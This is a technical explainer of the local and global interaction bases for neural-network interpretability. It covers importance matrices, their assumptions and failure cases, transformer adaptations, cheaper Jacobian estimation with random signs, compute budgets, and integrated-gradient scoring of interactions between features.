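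For the global interaction basis, G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Whitening divides f₁ by 3 and leaves f₂ unchanged, so in the new coordinates y = 0.3f̃₁ + f̃₂ and the Jacobian is (0.3, 1) on every input. The importance matrix has rows (0.09, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.09 and 0, with eigenvectors along (0.3, 1) and (1, −0.3). The coordinate along the first eigenvector is (0.3f̃₁ + f̃₂)/√1.09. Multiplying it by √1.09 gives 0.1f₁ + f₂, so the only remaining feature equals the output.

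In the original coordinates, the eigenvector (1, −0.3) corresponds to the direction (10, −1), and a step along it leaves y unchanged. This discarded direction is almost the same as the one PCA ranks first. Discarding it loses about 92% of the variance of f₁ without changing the output. This makes the global interaction basis a poor tool for reconstructing activations or finding everything a layer stores.

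The importance matrix matters even more when the output has several components. If y₁ = 3f̃₁ and y₂ = f̃₂, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and f̃₁ comes first because its mean squared effect is nine times as large. Here the eigenvalues equal the variances of the resulting features, but they are not in general shares of the output's variance. In a nonlinear network, they average squared derivatives, which describe only small changes.

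### Independence from the choice of coordinates

After an invertible change of coordinates R, the whitened activations differ from the original whitened activations by at most a rotation or reflection Q. The importance matrix in whitened coordinates changes from M̃ to QM̃Qᵀ, so Q transforms its eigenvectors in the same way as the activations. The activations therefore have the same coordinates along those eigenvectors as before, apart from possible changes of sign.

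The small example shows the difference from PCA. Let the new entries be g₁ = f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = f₂, which have variances 10 and 1 and covariance 1. The output is then y = 0.1g₁ + 0.9g₂. The network computes the same function as before, but the first principal component is now proportional to g₁ + 0.11g₂, or f₁ + 1.11f₂ in the old entries, instead of f₁ alone. The global interaction basis still has y as its only feature, with the single eigenvalue 0.01 × 10 + 0.81 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.09.

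The exception is when eigenvalues repeat. Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated features of variance 1, and the network copies each to its own output. The importance matrix is the identity, so every rotation of the two features is an equally valid interaction basis. PCA has the same problem when variances are equal. Unlike independent component analysis, the interaction basis doesn't use the shape of the features' distributions to separate them. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, the space that the features span is more reliable than the individual directions.

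### Where the assumptions can fail

Both assumptions about the Hessian are strong, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. They cite James Martens and Roger Grosse, who tested the assumptions on small networks and used them to approximate the Hessian with little computation. Grosse and co-authors later extended the approximation to transformers and used it to prune networks. The approximation is useful for those purposes, but it could still misrank individual features.

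The assumption that activations and Jacobians are independent looks especially doubtful for sparse features. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on 1% of inputs and zero otherwise, and the output responds to it with a derivative of 1 on those inputs only. The average of the squared activation times the squared derivative is 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1. The product of the separate averages is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is 100 times too small. This case is plausible because later layers often respond to a variable only in the contexts where it occurs. The product can also be too large. If a feature has the value 10 on half the inputs and zero on the rest, and the output responds to it with a derivative of 1 only on the other half, the true average is zero, but the product of averages is 50 × 0.5 = 25.

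Ignoring the links between layers can hide freedoms, meaning ways to change the weights without changing the output. In the network y = w₂w₁x with both weights equal to 1, a slight increase in w₁ can be offset by lowering w₂. If x has a mean square of 1, the Hessian is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has zero curvature along (1, −1). Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero leaves the identity, which has no free direction. This does not affect the interaction basis here, because whitening removes the arbitrary scale of the hidden activation, but whitening does not account for freedoms that involve several nonlinear layers.

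A more basic limitation is that derivatives can miss a feature that determines the output. Suppose a feature f is always either −5 or 5, and later layers compute ReLU(f + 1) − ReLU(f − 1). The result is 0 when f = −5 and 2 when f = 5, so it depends entirely on f. But the derivative is zero at both values, so the procedure assigns f zero importance and drops it. Small changes to the weights that produce f don't alter the output on the data, so those weights are free to vary even though f itself is essential. A network that turns a score into a firm yes or no could contain many such features. Switching a feature to its other value would reveal its effect.

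Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for a basis that doesn't need the two independence assumptions. They think this may be possible only with an overcomplete set of directions, which would connect their framework to superposition.

### Choosing the final layer

The importance matrix measures effects on a chosen final layer. In the degeneracy paper, that layer is the network's output. For a language model, the output is the logits, the scores the model assigns to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. An alternative is the last hidden state, the vector that the unembedding matrix W_U turns into logits. If J is now the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the last hidden state, the importance matrix is the mean of JᵀJ for the last hidden state and the mean of JᵀW_UᵀW_U J for the logits.

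The last hidden state is smaller than the logits, with 768 entries in GPT-2 Small compared with about 50,000, but using it makes the basis depend on the choice of coordinates again, which the basis was meant to avoid. One can stretch the last hidden state by an invertible matrix R and replace W_U with W_U R⁻¹ without changing any logit. The importance matrix then becomes the mean of JᵀRᵀRJ, so the features of every earlier layer can change. Rotations don't cause this problem, because RᵀR is then the identity, and they are the simplest changes of coordinates that preserve the model before a transformer's final normalisation. The problem arises after that normalisation, where W_U can also compensate for a stretch.

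The size of the vocabulary is a weaker objection to using the logits than it seems. In GPT-2 Small, W_UᵀW_U is only 768 × 768, and one can factor it as AᵀA with a square matrix A. Multiplying the last hidden state by A gives 768 numbers with exactly the same importance matrix as all the logits.

Logits have a different drawback, because squared error weights all tokens equally. A change of 1 in the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 counts as much as the same change for a token with probability 0.5, although it affects the prediction far less. Adding the same number to every logit also counts as a change, even though it leaves the probabilities the same. KL divergence corrects both problems. For small changes, it weights the squared error by the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. A change in the logit of a single token with probability pᵢ has weight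 pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for the likely token and about 0.0001 for the unlikely one, and a uniform shift has weight zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that using KL divergence would leave their argument about free parameters largely the same. It could still reorder the features considerably, because a feature that mostly changes the logits of unlikely tokens would fall in the ranking.

If the aim is to explain a language model's predictions, the logits with KL weights are in principle the most defensible choice. The later paper leaves the final layer in its principal-component coordinates without whitening it. The rotation does not affect the importance matrix, but whitening would have given small variations in the output as much weight as large ones. There, Bushnaq and colleagues also report that measuring effects on the next layer instead of the final one gave similar results with less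 computation, and they focused on that local version.

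## Building a basis layer by layer: the local interaction basis

The global interaction basis ranks a layer's directions by their effect on the final layer. This doesn't guarantee simple connections between features in adjacent layers, which someone tracing a computation step by step needs. The local interaction basis (LIB) therefore ranks directions by their effect on the next layer.

LIB measures effects on the next layer's basis features, which it has already scaled by their importance to the layer after that. The procedure therefore starts at the final layer and works backwards. Using the next layer's raw activations would make importance depend on arbitrary scaling. Multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but everything that feeds into that activation would look 100 times as important when effects are squared.

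### Preparing the network

The first step is to choose which layers to include. Each must be a function of the previous one alone, so each has to contain everything from earlier in the network that can still affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call such a layer a causal cut. In a fully connected network, any hidden layer qualifies. They recommend choosing layers that are close together, such as those after every attention and MLP block, because skipping several layers would leave out the steps in between.

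The next step is to fold the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums, into the weights. For a neuron that computes ReLU(2x + 3), the input activation x becomes (1, x) and the weight 2 becomes (3, 2). An extra row (1, 0) in the weight matrix passes the 1 on to the next layer. A ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged, but with other activation functions it may have to bypass the nonlinearity.

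After folding, an input of zero gives an output of zero, as the method for measuring connections between features requires. Folding also lets us subtract the mean by matrix multiplication. If an entry f has a mean of 5, multiplying the row (−5, 1) by the vector (1, f) gives f − 5. The matrix H below does this for every entry and leaves the constant unchanged.

### The algorithm

1. For every chosen layer, record the activations over the dataset, centre them with H, and compute their covariance matrix G = UᵀDU.
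2. At the final layer, rotate the centred activations onto their principal components without rescaling them. The basis there is C = UH.
3. Move back one layer and whiten its centred activations, dropping directions with almost no variance. This gives f̃ = (D^(1/2))⁺UHf. The plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which here takes the reciprocal of every nonzero entry and leaves the zeros as they are.
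4. On each input x, compute the Jacobian J̃(x) of the next layer's finished features with respect to f̃.
5. Average J̃(x)ᵀJ̃(x) over the data to get the importance matrix M, and write it as VᵀΛV. The constant coordinate stays out of this step.
6. Rotate f̃ by V, drop the directions with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the first chosen layer.

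The complete transformation for every layer before the last is

f̂ = Cf, with C = Λ^(1/2) V (D^(1/2))⁺ U H

The global basis uses the same formula with a different M. The rotation V has to come before the scaling because the eigenvalues in Λ belong to the rotated axes. Two later equations in the same appendix of the LIB paper reverse Λ^(1/2) and V, but the pseudocode uses the order given here.

Steps 5 and 6 amount to a singular value decomposition of all the Jacobians stacked vertically. With 1,000 inputs and 60 features in the next layer, the stack has 60,000 rows, each the gradient of one feature on one input. The right singular vectors of the stack are the eigenvectors of M, and its singular values are the square roots of M's eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. This is a principal component analysis of the gradients without subtracting their mean. Subtracting the mean could erase important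 directions. For example, if the next layer had a single feature that depended linearly on f̃, every gradient would be the same, and subtracting the mean would reduce them all to zero.

### Why the rotation should simplify interactions

Ideally, each feature in one layer interacts strongly with only a few features in the next. For a single Jacobian, the singular value decomposition achieves this. If the right singular vectors are the axes of the earlier layer and the left singular vectors are the axes of the later layer, each feature in the earlier layer affects at most one feature in the later layer.

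The Jacobian is different for each input in a dataset, and LIB has already fixed the next layer's axes when it chooses the current layer's. Bushnaq and colleagues stack the Jacobians and decompose the result. They describe this as a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, inspired by methods for decomposing arrays with more than two dimensions, and have not proven that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

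The rotation guarantees only that two different features in a layer have effects on the next layer that are perpendicular on average. Both can still affect the same features. Suppose a layer has two whitened features, f̃₁ and f̃₂, which are also uncorrelated with unit variance within each of two contexts. In context A, which makes up 75% of the data, the next layer's features are 2f̃₁ and f̃₂. In context B, they are f̃₂ and 2f̃₁. The importance matrix is diag(4, 1), which is already diagonal, so the method keeps f̃₁ and f̃₂ as its axes. Yet over the whole dataset, each of them affects both features in the next layer, so all four edges between the layers are nonzero, even though only two are active on any one input.

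### Changes for transformers

In a transformer, the residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP blocks. Information can bypass an MLP's hidden neurons through the stream, so those neurons alone are not a causal cut. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore join the stream and the activations of the parallel component into one vector before choosing the basis. In their small transformer for modular addition, the stream has 128 entries and the MLP has 512 neurons, so a layer taken in the middle of the MLP has 640 entries plus the constant.

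In *rib (LIB)*, this rewritten model is a series of modules, each of which takes the unmodified output of the previous one. It computes the same thing as the original model, but one LIB feature can now combine entries of the stream with MLP neurons, because the rotation treats the joined vector as a single layer.

LayerNorm needs separate treatment. It divides each centred entry by the standard deviation of all the entries, so every input affects every output. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, that makes 768² = 589,824 interactions for an operation that only rescales a vector.

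Bushnaq and colleagues split LayerNorm into two layers. The first computes the variance and appends it to the stream as an extra entry, and the second uses it to rescale the other entries. For example, (3, −3) becomes (3, −3, 9) and then (1, −1). In the first layer, each entry connects to its own copy and to the variance. In the second, each entry connects only to its own rescaled value, while the variance connects to every rescaled value. This leaves 3,072 interactions across the two layers. LIB keeps the variance as a separate feature and doesn't rotate it into the others. Each transformer block then has six layers of features: one before, one between and one after the two halves of LayerNorm, for both attention and the MLP.

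The last change concerns token positions. The covariance matrix is an average over positions, as in the global basis. The importance matrix also has to account for attention, which lets a feature at one position affect features at later positions. It is the sum of the squared effects over all pairs of positions, divided by the number of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate this sum with random combinations of positions to save computation.

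### How the local and global matrices differ

The equations in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper imply how the local and global importance matrices come to differ over several layers, although the paper doesn't write this out.

Let J_l(x) be the Jacobian from layer l to layer l + 1 in the original coordinates, before any whitening, and let S_l = C_lᵀC_l. If v is a small change to the activation of layer l, then vᵀS_l v is the squared length of the change in that layer's LIB features. The Jacobian in step 4 is C_(l+1) J_l(x), followed on the right by the matrix that undoes the whitening. Multiplying out M and converting it back to the original coordinates cancels the whitening. On the directions that the method retains, this leaves

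S_l = mean over x of J_l(x)ᵀ S_(l+1) J_l(x), with S_final = I

S_l is therefore the local importance matrix in the original coordinates, and every S after the first includes the importance of the layers that follow. Two steps before the final layer, with Jacobians J₁ and then J₂, the two versions are

- local: mean of J₁ᵀ (mean of J₂ᵀJ₂) J₁
- global: mean of J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀJ₂J₁

The local interaction basis (LIB) averages the later sensitivity over the data before combining it with the current step's Jacobian, whereas the global version multiplies the Jacobians on each input and then averages the product. The results agree if the later sensitivity is uncorrelated with the current step's Jacobian. LIB therefore adds an independence assumption to the two assumptions that Bushnaq and colleagues needed to derive the global basis from the Hessian.

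The same nested average appears in work on training algorithms that use second derivatives. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) proposes, as an approximation, passing one expected curvature matrix backwards through the network instead of a separate matrix for every data point. *BackPACK* (2019) explains that each layer receives N matrices for N inputs in the exact version and one averaged matrix in the approximate version. The recursion starts from the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. For a squared-error loss, these are proportional to the identity matrix, which is also LIB's starting point. If the aim is to measure effects on the final layer, the local matrix approximates the global one in the same sense.

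The error can grow with depth. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and each of five successive steps multiplies a feature by 2 in the first context and by 0 in the second. The feature's mean squared effect on the final layer is half of 4⁵, or 512. The local recursion averages 4 and 0 at every step, which gives 2⁵ = 32. If every step multiplies another feature by √2 in both contexts, its mean squared effect is also 32, and the local recursion gives exactly that value. The local matrix therefore assigns the two features equal importance, although the first has 16 times the mean squared effect of the second.

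The local and global interaction bases have fewer layers at which to differ in a shallow network. At the layer just before the final one, both use the same Jacobian and give the same matrix. If the last step is linear, its Jacobian is the same on every input, so the two also agree one layer earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues found similar results for the two bases on their modular addition transformer, but that network has only one attention layer and one MLP, followed by a linear map to the output. Apart from small numerical differences, the bases can differ there only at the layer before attention, so their similarity is weak evidence that they would agree in a deep network.

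Transformers introduce a second difference between the global and local matrices, because a change at one token can reach a later token by several routes. Routes through different intermediate tokens may have opposite effects that cancel in the final layer. The global matrix accounts for this cancellation because it adds the effects before squaring them. The local matrix squares the effects at each step separately, so it treats the change as important even when its effects on the output cancel.

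### Linear networks

In a fully connected network without nonlinearities, the Jacobian from one layer to the next is the weight matrix, whatever the input. Averaging early or late therefore gives the same result, and the local and global bases are the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show in the degeneracy paper that the interactions also become diagonal, so each feature affects exactly one feature in the next layer.

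Their proof works backwards through the network with one singular value decomposition per layer. A shorter proof uses the facts that CᵀC = S by definition and that the whitening makes the features uncorrelated. In a linear network, the final activation is y = Af for some matrix A, so S = AᵀA. Any C with CᵀC = AᵀA must be A followed by a rotation or reflection, so the features are the final activations in rotated axes. The axes that make them uncorrelated are the principal components of y. Every layer therefore has the same features with the same values, provided the variances along these components are distinct.

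In one small network, the first layer is (a, b), where a and b are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The second layer is (a + b, b), and the third and final layer subtracts the second entry from the first and doubles the second, giving (a, 2b). The final layer's principal components are 2b, with variance 4, and a, with variance 1. In the second layer, LIB's first feature is twice the second entry and its second feature is the first entry minus the second, which again gives 2b and a. The first layer has the same two features. Each step between layers has three nonzero weights in the original coordinates but only two in the new ones, both equal to 1.

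This basis makes a linear network look as if it only copies its features from layer to layer, however complicated its weights are. This fits the degeneracy paper's view that linear steps compute nothing new. It also means that LIB doesn't show intermediate sums, such as a + b in this example, even if someone has a reason to care about them.

*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) defines a condition under which the weights alone give one-to-one connections. It calls two neighbouring layers lined up when the input patterns of the later weight matrix (its right singular vectors) match the output patterns of the earlier one and have the same strengths. LIB doesn't require this condition in a linear network because it derives the axes from the data and the later layers, not from each weight matrix separately.

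With nonlinearities, the two bases may not agree, and the connections may not be one-to-one. The swapped features above did not have one-to-one connections, and in the following example the two bases disagree.

### A case where the two bases disagree

Suppose a layer has two whitened features, and the data comes from two equally common contexts. In context A, the next layer responds only to the first feature, and in context B it responds only to the second. The later layers multiply their input by 2 in context A and by 0 in context B.

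| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian to the next layer | diag(1, 0) | diag(0, 0.5) |
| Factor applied by later layers | 2 | 0 |
| Jacobian to the final layer | diag(2, 0) | diag(0, 0) |

The global importance matrix averages the squares of the last row, which gives diag(2, 0), so it drops the second feature. This is correct for the output, because the next layer responds to that feature only when later layers discard the result.

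In the local version, the later layers' squared factors, 4 and 0, average to 2, so the next layer's matrix is S = diag(2, 2). Combining this average with the current step gives ½ × 2 × diag(1, 0) + ½ × 2 × diag(0, 0.25) = diag(1, 0.25). The local basis keeps both features, but it halves the true importance of the first and gives the second a quarter of the importance it gives the first.

As this example shows, LIB can keep directions that the global basis drops. But the global basis also drops any direction that LIB drops for having exactly zero importance, as long as no intermediate layer has lost directions for lack of variance. If the local matrix gives a direction v zero importance, then on every input v either has no effect on the next layer or affects it only along directions that have zero importance there. Applying this argument at each layer shows that v can't affect the final layer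 on any input, to first order. The condition about variance matters because LIB drops unvarying directions from the next layer before measuring effects on it, while the global basis still counts derivatives that pass through them.

In the degeneracy paper, Bushnaq and colleagues claim more broadly that any loss of rank in a later step's importance matrix must also reduce the rank of the matrix from the current layer to the final one. They base this on writing the Jacobian to the final layer as a product of Jacobians between adjacent layers. With layers of equal width, the claim is true on each input separately, but averaging over inputs can restore the lost rank. Suppose the final layer depends only on the first entry of the next layer, and the current step copies f₁ into that entry in context A and f₂ in context B. Every input leaves one direction unused, f₂ in A and f₁ in B, but the average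 importance matrix is diag(0.5, 0.5), so neither basis drops anything. A step that ignores part of its input therefore reduces the number of features in the layer just before it, but not necessarily in earlier ones.

### Choosing between local and global

The global basis is better for finding which directions in a layer affect the output. It measures that effect directly, to first order, and keeps track of which inputs each effect occurs on. Unlike LIB, it also gives the same answer for a layer no matter which other layers the analysis includes. In the example with two contexts, leaving out the middle layer would make the final layer the "next" one, and the local matrix would also become diag(2, 0). Adding a layer to the graph can thus bring back a feature in the layer before it, even though the network is the same.

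LIB suits a graph of connections between adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues give this reason for the local choice in their summary of the work, saying it is meant "to simplify interactions". By construction, the effects of LIB features on the next layer's features are perpendicular on average. The global basis guarantees this only for effects on the final layer, from which we may learn little about the edges in between.

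Keeping the second feature in the example can even be useful, because explaining how the next layer gets its values in context B requires that feature, although nothing later uses the result. But the "importance" that LIB assigns to it then reflects its effect on an intermediate step, not on the network's behaviour. Comparing the two matrices would reveal such features.

Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the local version because it takes less computation and gave similar results. These are sound practical reasons for using it on the networks they compared. In a deep network where the context switches whole chains of layers on or off, it would be worth computing the global matrix for at least a few layers before relying on the local ranking.

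## Computing the Jacobians at an affordable cost

Both interaction bases depend on an average of JᵀJ over a dataset, and computing the Jacobians takes far more work than the rest of the method. Neural network software finds derivatives by backpropagation, which takes one number in a later layer and computes its derivative with respect to every earlier value. Each backward pass therefore gives one row of the Jacobian, so if the next layer has 60 features, each input needs 60 passes. That is manageable for a small fully connected network, but a transformer needs a separate row for every feature at every token.

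### The cost of token positions

Each entry of a transformer's Jacobian is indexed by a feature and a position in the next layer and a feature and a position in the current one. GPT-2 Small takes up to 1,024 tokens, so at width 768 one full sequence needs 768 × 1,024 = 786,432 backward passes for each step between layers. Layers that concatenate the residual stream with another component's activations are wider. For example, a layer in the middle of an MLP has width 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 and needs 3.9 million passes.

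Storage is also a problem. Between two layers of width 768, the full Jacobian for one sequence of 1,024 tokens has 786,432² entries, or about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. About half of the entries are zero, because a token cannot affect earlier ones.

The method needs only the importance matrix, not the individual entries of the Jacobians. This matrix has 768 × 768 entries and adds up products of derivatives over all pairs of positions, so a random sample can estimate it.

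### Replacing positions with random signs

Bushnaq and colleagues use stochastic sources, a technique from particle physics. Take one feature of the next layer and one input position, and let g_s be the gradient of that feature at position s with respect to the activation at the input position. The importance matrix needs the sum of g_s g_sᵀ over all T positions. Now draw a random sign φ_s, either +1 or −1, for every position. The product φ_s φ_s′ is always 1 when s and s′ are the same position and averages to zero otherwise, so the matrix of these products averages to the identity. It follows that

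Σ_s g_s g_sᵀ = average over random signs of (Σ_s φ_s g_s)(Σ_s φ_s g_s)ᵀ

The sum Σ_s φ_s g_s is the gradient of a single number, the feature's values at all positions added up with random signs. One backward pass computes this gradient for every input position.

Suppose a feature at two positions responds to the same input entry with derivatives 3 and 1. Computing the exact sum of squares, 9 + 1 = 10, takes two passes. A single pass with random signs gives (3 + 1)² = 16 if the signs are equal and (3 − 1)² = 4 if they differ. These two results are equally likely, and their average is 10.

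With R independent sets of signs, each feature needs R passes instead of T. The time for one pass grows roughly in proportion to T, so the total time falls from order T² to order RT. For GPT-2 Small, using one set of signs reduces the number of passes from 786,432 to 768. Each pass returns a table of 1,024 × 768 numbers. The program can multiply the table by its own transpose, add the product to a running total and discard the table.

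### Where one source is enough

An MLP processes each token separately, so the gradient at an input position comes only from the same position in the next layer. The backward pass returns φ_t g_t, and the sign φ_t cancels when we multiply this vector by its own transpose, so one source gives the exact result. For example, if the derivatives 3 and 1 belong to two separate tokens, the pass returns ±3 at one and ±1 at the other, and the squares always sum to 10. LayerNorm also treats tokens separately, so only the attention layers add noise to the local importance matrices.

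Bushnaq and colleagues use the same sources to measure connections between features faster. They describe one source as exact for MLP layers in general, but their formula for connection strengths sums the contributions from all positions before squaring. The example would again give 16 or 4, so those strengths are only estimates even for an MLP.

Their error formula also bounds the noise in attention layers. For derivatives a_s, the variance of a one-source estimate is 2[(Σa_s²)² − Σa_s⁴]. In the example this is 2(100 − 82) = 36, which matches the deviation of 6 in either direction. The standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value, and averaging over sequences reduces it. With 500 sequences of similar importance, the signs cause a random error of at most about 6% in the mean squared effect of any direction chosen in advance.

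Extra computing time is better spent on new data than on more sources, because each new sequence adds new signs as well as new text. Let σ_d² be the variance between sequences and σ_s² the variance from one set of signs. With n sequences and R sources for each, the total variance is (σ_d² + σ_s²/R)/n. For a fixed budget B = nR, this equals (Rσ_d² + σ_s²)/B, which is smallest at R = 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used one source in all their experiments and found that its error in attention layers was typically small compared with the error from the limited dataset.

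Summing the features with random signs as well could reduce the computation further. They tried this and found large errors, even with as many random sources as features. For example, a network that copies two whitened features unchanged has the identity as its importance matrix. With two random sources on one input, there is a 50% chance that the two sign patterns are the same or exact opposites. The estimate then has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so one useful direction appears to have no effect. Averaging over inputs reduces the error, but two exact passes would avoid it entirely with the same amount of computation.

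Some later software does randomise the features. *jspace-lenses* provides matrices for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of width 3,584, computed with 32 random projections and 1,000 prompts. These matrices estimate the average of the Jacobian, not of JᵀJ. Even if the software draws fresh signs for every prompt, the expected random error is about √(3,584/32,000), or a third of the matrix's overall size.

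### Published budgets

For GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the principal component analysis on 50,000 sequences, or 51 million tokens. They used only 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens, for the Jacobian step, which took about 24 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs. If the time grows in proportion to the number of passes, computing every position separately would have taken about 24,600 GPU-hours, or nearly three years on one A100.

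TinyStories-1M, a language model trained on simple children's stories, has a residual stream of width 64, which made it practical to compute the Jacobians on 50,000 sequences, or 10 million tokens. Computation still limited how much data this step could use, whereas the principal component analysis ran on 99% of the dataset.

The importance matrix is a sum over data, so several GPUs can share a large run by each processing some of the sequences and adding their results. The code library *rib (LIB)* supports this, and it can also build the graph for just one section of a language model. Building only one section saves time, but the basis then ranks features by their effect on the end of that section, which may differ from their effect on the model's output.

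### Is the local basis cheaper?

Bushnaq and colleagues preferred the local interaction basis as needing less compute, but they did not publish timings comparing the two methods. Counting the operations suggests the difference need not be large.

One backward pass from the final layer gives the gradients at every earlier layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks with six layers of features each, so a full pass takes 72 steps. The global basis needs 768 full passes if the final layer is the last hidden state. The local basis needs at least 768 passes through each step separately, which is the same amount of work, and more where the joined layers are wider. If the program starts a new set of passes for every layer, the global basis takes 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 steps for each output feature instead of 72, about 36 times as many.

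The global computation can also fill the importance matrices of all layers in any order, whereas the local method has to finish them one at a time.

The number of passes also depends on the width of the output. The CIFAR-10 image classifier that Bushnaq and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 60 neurons and ten outputs. The global basis needs only ten passes through its three steps, whereas the local basis needs 60 + 60 + 10 = 130 single-step passes. A language model, by contrast, has roughly 50,000 logits. Starting a pass from each logit would take about 65 times as many passes as starting from the 768 entries of the last hidden state, although the factorisation of W_UᵀW_U described earlier makes these extra passes unnecessary.

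*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, does a closely related calculation, averaging Jacobians from each layer to the final one over 1,000 prompts. Each backward pass starts from the same entry at all positions at once and gives one row for every layer. The global importance matrix needs the same passes with random signs added. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, ran Anthropic's method on a laptop-class Apple chip with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

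*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, timed the calculation on GPT-2 Medium, which has width 1,024. The time for a pass grew linearly with the number of layers it crossed, and the author concludes that once the earliest layer is computed, the rest take no extra time. On an L4, a much slower GPU than the A100, 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 6.7 hours. At that rate, the 512,000 tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues used would take about 27 hours, close to the 24 hours they needed on a smaller model. The comparison is rough, because their sequences were eight times as long, their graph had more layers, and the post's timings don't include multiplying the gradients together. Still, it gives no reason to think that finding a global basis must take a lot of compute.

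The local version only needs to keep one step's intermediate values in memory during a backward pass, which matters for large models. It also has source noise only at the 12 attention steps, whereas nearly every global matrix includes paths through attention. On a model as small as GPT-2, neither advantage seems large enough to decide between the two bases.

### Thresholds for dropping directions

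Rounding errors can easily exceed the default variance threshold of 10⁻¹⁵. 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, so if the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1,000, a direction with no variance can have a computed eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁴. Whitening then divides its coordinate by the square root of that eigenvalue, 0.01, which can make rounding noise look like an ordinary feature. The second step will still usually rank it near the bottom.

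A common alternative threshold is the largest eigenvalue multiplied by the number of dimensions and the numerical precision. With 768 dimensions and 32-bit numbers, this drops eigenvalues below about 0.01% of the largest. That could remove real features in GPT-2, whose activations at the first token are unusually large and inflate the largest eigenvalue. Computing the covariance matrix with 64-bit numbers lowers the threshold to about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the largest eigenvalue, which largely avoids this problem.

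If the next step is linear, dropping features causes a mean squared error in the next layer's features equal to the sum of the dropped features' eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, dropping the last feature loses about 0.009% of the total. An importance threshold set as a limit on this percentage is easier to interpret than a fixed cutoff, although the true error may differ in a nonlinear network.

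There may be no obvious point at which to cut off the spectrum. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that capturing 90% of the spectral variance in GPT-2 Medium's averaged Jacobians took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. This suggests that we shouldn't expect a language model's directions to divide neatly into used and unused ones, although these Jacobians are not importance matrices.

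### Signs of too little data

To check for errors in the code, *JLence* compares its Jacobians with finite differences, which are computed by changing the activation slightly and measuring the response. The two agree to within about 1–2%.

A good way to estimate sampling error is to compute the matrix on two halves of the data that share no text. Both estimates contain the same true matrix, so their difference is only noise. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error of the combined estimate is about half this difference. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, the error fell in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Matching layer 20's precision at layer 4 would therefore take about 16 times as much data. The local basis may have a similar problem, because errors in a later layer's basis carry over to all earlier ones.

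Individual features can differ between the halves even when the matrices are similar. Suppose the true importance matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.98, and sampling adds 0.02 to the off-diagonal entries. The eigenvectors then rotate by about 32 degrees, whereas the same error would rotate them by only about 2 degrees if the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.5. When eigenvalues are close, we should compare the spaces that groups of features span before concluding that the data is insufficient.

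A small sample can also make directions look unused. In a layer of width 768, the centred activations of 500 tokens span at most 499 dimensions, so at least 269 directions appear to have no variance. This isn't a problem with 51 million tokens, but the Jacobian step for GPT-2 Small used only 500 sequences. If the next layer responds to a direction in only one of every 1,000 sequences, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Comparing two halves of the sample can't reveal this, because the direction would be missing from both.

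Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset used for TinyStories-1M may be one reason the local interaction basis compared better with principal components there than on GPT-2 Small. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data, because they judged that even a similar improvement would fall short of what they wanted from the method.

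## Measuring interactions and testing whether a basis is good

Bushnaq and colleagues use an interaction graph to record how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next, which an interaction basis alone doesn't show. The nodes are the basis features of each layer, and each edge between adjacent layers is weighted by the strength of the interaction. One can build the same kind of graph for principal components, neurons or any other basis, so it also provides a way to compare bases.

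### Scoring one feature's influence on another

A simple score would multiply a feature's value by the derivative of the next feature with respect to it. This fails when the next feature has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where y rises with x from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the score would be zero, even though y would fall from 1 to 0 if x were set to 0.

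Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the actual activation. With a baseline of zero, the influence of feature j on feature i of the next layer is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ [∂F_i/∂z_j at z = αf(x)] dα

Here f(x) is the earlier layer's activation on input x, F is the function that turns it into the next layer's features, and α scales the whole activation up from zero. In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Since 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in y is attributed to x. In general, one estimates the integral from the gradients at a series of points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using between 20 and 300 points.

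### What the axioms settle

The case for this formula rests on a list of properties that a fair score should have. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post explaining why the team behind the local interaction basis (LIB) chose integrated gradients, gives five:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores of all the earlier features add up to the value of the next feature.
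- A feature gets a score of zero if the next feature doesn't depend on it.
- If a next-layer feature is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- If one rotates the axes so that the activation lies along a single axis, that axis gets the whole score.

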